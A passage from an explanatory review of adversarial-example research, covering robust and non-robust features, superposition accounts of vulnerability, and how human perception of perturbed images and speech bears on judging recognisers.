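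A standard robustness score would be a poor way to choose among such networks. Across the 17 hearing networks that Feather and colleagues compared, robustness had a correlation of 0.63 with the recognisability of metamers, but this mostly came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained ones, there was no obvious relationship. Recognition by other networks was a better indicator, as people usually recognised a network's metamers when other networks did. Researchers could therefore test sounds on several unrelated networks and discard the unpromising ones before recruiting listeners.

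Adversarially trained versions of Whisper already exist for whole sentences, but they may be robust only to some kinds of attack. Liao and colleagues tested four. A standard gradient attack on the waveform, computed on the ordinary Whisper, raised their word error rates only from about 6% to between 8% and 10%. The vocoder attack raised them to between 67% and 71%, while people still understood the recordings. These recognisers had learned to withstand added noise without learning to follow speech as people do. A recogniser used as a guide for listeners would probably need training against speech-like changes as well.

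A model of how people hear speech, such as PARROT, might guide the search more directly than a recogniser. A program would have to be able to calculate how the model's predicted answer changes with each sample of the waveform, or estimate this from many trial changes. The model's predictions would also have to hold for sounds optimised against it. Agreement with listeners on natural or randomly noisy speech isn't enough, because optimisation will favour sounds on which the model and people differ. Whatever guide is used, people would have to listen to the optimised sounds. Their answers could then be used to correct the model before the next search, much as Wei and colleagues used people's judgements to retrain a network on ambiguous digits.

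## What a perceived target shows about features

If most people who look at an altered picture name the target, that doesn't by itself show that the network recognises objects the way people do. The conclusion also depends on what the network's features are. In the best-known account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label.

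### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

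It is robustly useful if it still tends to have the right sign after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation from an allowed set Δ for every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make this average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label. Human perception affects these definitions only through Δ, which researchers choose as a set of changes that look small to people.

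### A toy case with 101 features

Suppose an input consists of 101 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. One strong feature has a mean of 2 times the label, and each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.2 times the label. The sign of the strong feature matches the label 97.7% of the time, but the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 57.9% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 20 times the label and a standard deviation of √100 = 10. This is the same ratio of mean to standard deviation as the strong feature has, so the sign of the sum also matches the label 97.7% of the time.

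Now an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.4 against the label. The last column is for the most accurate classifier, which sums twice the strong feature and 0.2 times each weak feature.

| | Strong feature | Sum of weak features | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread before | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 | 8 and 2.83 |
| Accuracy before | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean and spread after | 1.6 and 1 | −20 and 10 | −0.8 and 2.83 |
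| Accuracy after | 94.5% | 2.3% | 38.9% |

An observer who uses only the strong feature makes about three more mistakes per hundred inputs under the attack and would hardly notice it. After the rescaling, the strong feature and the weak sum both have a usefulness of 0.89 before the attack. The attack lowers the usefulness of the strong feature to 0.72 and that of the weak sum to −0.89.

Adding the weak features cuts errors from 2.3% to 0.2%, so ordinary training keeps them, as it does in the problem invented by Tsipras and colleagues. When they classified real pictures, adding weakly correlated pixels beyond a certain point made the classifier more accurate on unaltered pictures but less robust.

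Whether the weak features count as fragile depends on the norm. Shifting all 100 of them by 0.4 gives an L2 norm of 4. Shifting the strong feature alone by 4 has the same L2 norm and also cuts its accuracy to 2.3%. Under an L2 limit, then, the weak features are no easier to reverse than the strong one. An attacker with that limit needs a feature that predicts the label but barely varies, such as one with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. That feature is right 97.7% of the time, and a shift of 0.4 reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for normally distributed data. In their model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that the data imply.

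### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed a photograph of, say, a cat until an ordinary network labelled it "deer". They then labelled the picture "deer" themselves, although it still looked like a cat. They did this for a whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on natural photographs with the correct labels. The perturbations of CIFAR-10 pictures had an L2 norm of 0.5, which would change each pixel by about 2 of 255 brightness levels if spread evenly.

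| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, each class always moved to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest accuracy but provides the best evidence. If every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", a network that learns what cats visibly look like will wrongly call natural cats "deer". The new network could therefore do well on natural photographs only by learning from the perturbations.

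With random labels, some of the accuracy may come from faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a linear classifier that could use only features proven to be robust. The classifier reached 23.5%, well above chance, on natural CIFAR-10 pictures after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8% after training on the set with fixed label changes. So visible features explain part of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels, but they can't explain the 43.7% from fixed label changes.

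Goh's reply was one of several that the online journal Distill published together. Another, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), found a weakness in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. Goh and the original team agree that such mixtures can't explain the result of the fixed-label experiment, because the attack would flip only the useless part, and the useful part would teach the new network the wrong label.

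Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, then collected the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures classified 49.7% of the natural test pictures correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. Even a new network trained on pictures of clothing, labelled as digits by a digit-recognition network, correctly classified 91% of real handwritten digits.

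In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answer that passing on a network's features in this way is what they claim happens. If those features didn't predict anything in natural pictures, the new network would have learned nothing useful. This seems right about prediction, but Wallace's result means that learning from wrong labels isn't in itself a sign of patterns people can't see. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green in the picture, which people can see too.

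### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network without containing useful features. At each step, the program moved the picture toward the target label for the attacked network and toward the original label for ten other networks. The attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time. Newly trained networks gave the target label for 0.8% of the pictures, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

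Nakkiran then repeated the experiment, this time always changing a given class to the same wrong label. Networks trained on the standard perturbations classified 23.7% of natural pictures correctly, while those trained on the new perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly. The second group had learned to match the visible object with its wrong label.

Fragility can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made a set of nearly all-black and all-white pictures and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell black from white even if every pixel changes by up to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer after a change of 0.01. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels, the network was still robust.

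Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also point out that the perturbations from which networks learned nothing were the ones that didn't transfer, which fits their view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile features.

The size of the perturbation seems to affect which kind of adversarial example an attack produces. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting point. They call an adversarial example a bug if it barely changes the other networks' answers. The threshold can be set at a tenth of the typical difference between natural pictures from the two classes. By this standard, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs when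 the perturbation was limited to 1 brightness level, compared with 0.2% at 8 levels. For an adversarially trained network, the share fell from 37% at 8 levels to 3.5% at 32.

Attacks strong enough to change what people see are therefore unlikely to depend on quirks of a single network. But four networks of the same design can share a pattern that no person uses, and the study didn't test people.

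### How useful the invisible patterns are

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image, with changes of at most 4 brightness levels. Networks trained only on the perturbed, relabelled images reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The targets were random, so the leakage that Goh measured may explain some of this accuracy.

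They also trained networks adversarially to suppress the fragile features. On the tissue slides, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. But on versions of the slides with blur, noise or altered contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. The fragile features help with clean images from the same source but seem to reduce accuracy on other images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that such patterns should be called useful. They made two versions of a photograph collection, one with only the robust features of a labelling network and one with only its non-robust features. They then trained different kinds of network on each version and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned, relative to training on natural pictures. Networks trained with labels reached 88% of the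 natural score with robust features and 65% with non-robust ones. Networks that learned without labels, by removing noise from pictures, reached 86% and 14%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning. Both versions came from a network trained with labels, so the choice of network alone doesn't explain why only the robust features carried over. But a shortcut that works on new photographs is still predictive, so the result limits Ilyas and colleagues' claim without overturning it.

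### Interference between packed features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give a rival account that doesn't need invisible patterns. Networks seem to represent concepts as directions in their internal activations. A layer with 512 values can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. Representing more features than the layer has dimensions is called superposition. It works because any one picture contains only a few of the features.

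The cost is interference. Let h be the layer's activations, a the strength of each feature and v its direction, with a length of 1. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

where the sum is interference from all the other features.

Suppose the direction for "cat's ear" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, such as brickwork or a wheel rim. A natural picture might contain two of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the ear reading. An attacker who instead raises all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the picture contains nothing like an ear.

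People could use every one of those 50 features too. If someone amplified the perturbation, viewers might see a jumble of bricks and wheels but no cat. So when people fail to see the target, the network may still use the same features as people and differ only in how it packs them.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, a standard attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. But Gorton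 and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the most effective perturbation for a small network whose packing of features was known. A standard attack found perturbations that pointed in almost the same direction as predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the input features were independent, and 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to pack them alike. Similar packing is therefore a second explanation of transfer, besides shared fragile patterns.

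When Stevinson and colleagues forced ten classes through two dimensions in image networks, the predicted interference matched the attacks well (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten dimensions it matched poorly (0.16). They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't its only cause.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi joins the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack and so less interference. Elimadi used the same kind of small network, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the ordinary network kept all 100.

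The set-up makes this striking match likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the network's loss is the squared error of its reconstruction. Dropping all 70 weak features therefore adds very little to the loss, less than dropping a single strong one. There are also no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here just means weak. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and names real networks as the next step.

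### What follows if people see the target

If people name the target far more often than they do with equally strong perturbations aimed at something else, the perturbation must have changed features that people use, whichever account of networks is right. If the attacker computed the perturbation from the network alone, without a picture or recording of the target, the network must also respond to those features or to something correlated with them.

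Even when an observer perceives the target, the network may also use features that the observer doesn't. If the attacker in the toy case shifts every feature by 4 instead of 0.4, the strong feature's mean becomes −2, and the observer reports the target 97.7% of the time. But the best combination has moved by 88, and only 8 of that comes from the strong feature. The other 80, about 91% of the change in the classifier's score, comes from features that the observer doesn't use.

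The classifier's and the observer's boundaries also don't have to match. On an average input, the combined classifier switches to the target at a shift of 0.36, while the observer switches only at 2. Robust networks similarly switched before people did in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment.

Using a robust network as the guide makes the inference stronger. In the toy case, adversarial training against shifts of 0.4 would remove the weak features, because their mean is 0.2 and a shift of 0.4 reverses any feature with a mean below 0.4. The observer and the trained classifier would then share the one remaining feature. But success with a robust guide is evidence about the robust network. It doesn't show which features an ordinary network uses, and a company's speech recogniser will usually be an ordinary network.

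Seeing a cat after a large perturbation also doesn't show whether the patterns in a smaller, imperceptible one predict "cat". Such patterns can predict a class even when people don't see it in the picture. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from changes of about 2 brightness levels, in pictures that people would call mislabelled.

### What follows if people don't see it

When people don't see or hear the target, the result is harder to interpret because it can have quite different causes. The network may use patterns that mean nothing to people, or interference may let it reach the target through unrelated features. The perturbation may also contain familiar features that are too weak to perceive, or the test may miss what people perceived.

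In the toy case, the shift of 0.4 also moves the strong feature toward the target, and the observer's accuracy falls by 3.2 percentage points. An experiment would need about 570 inputs with the perturbation and 570 without it for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. A smaller experiment would probably miss it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the perturbation contains nothing people can use. Showing two versions of the same input side by side, one shifted toward the target and one away from it, would be far more sensitive, because differences between inputs would no longer hide the effect. Lepori and Firestone's listeners also did much better when choosing between two options than when transcribing.

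Amplifying a perturbation and presenting it alone helps to separate the causes. If people then recognise the target, the perturbation was too weak or hidden by the original. If they still can't, even with a forced choice, weakness is no longer a good explanation. The perturbation-only clips of Schönherr and colleagues, in which nobody recognised speech, are therefore stronger evidence against audible target words than the full recordings are. Amplification isn't a perfect control, though, because it also makes the network's unrelated patterns louder, and they may mask the familiar ones.

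It also doesn't distinguish foreign patterns from interference, because both could look like noise. To separate the two, researchers would have to identify which features the perturbation activates inside the network and show people examples of each one separately. If people could name most of these features, interference would be the better explanation. Model metamers are sounds and pictures that produce almost the same activations in a network as a natural sound or picture. People can't recognise many of them, which gives some reason to expect foreign patterns as well.

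### Whether such an input is still adversarial

Stevinson and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that a network misclassifies but a person would still classify correctly. Their formal definition requires only that the network's classification change within a limited distance of the original input. The two definitions give the same result for tiny perturbations but can give different results for large ones. For example, Tramèr and colleagues' pineapple in place of a goldfinch could be an adversarial example under the formal definition, even though a person would agree with a network that labels it "pineapple".

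In an invented task, researchers can compute the right answer after every perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues did this for a network with enough dimensions to keep its classes apart, and found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer had also changed the correct one. If they had kept the original labels, they would have counted those changes as successful attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures show the same problem for real photographs, where only people can supply the new label.

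If people clearly perceive the target instead of the original, the human rule is the better one for judging a recogniser. Under that rule, a program is correct if it outputs the target and wrong if it outputs the original sentence.

Many inputs won't be this clear. If 60 of 100 listeners report the original and 40 the target, a fair score would give partial credit for either transcript. If listeners hear both messages, as with a second voice in the background, a transcript with only the target is incomplete. If they hear neither message, the recogniser's confident answer is still an error.

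The recording can also still be an attack even though the recogniser's answer is now correct. Someone may have altered it to make a voice assistant unlock a door, and the person whose voice it imitates never gave that command. The recording would then deceive people as well as the machine. A more human-like recogniser wouldn't prevent this, because the words are audible. The assistant would need some way to check who is speaking and whether the recording is genuine.
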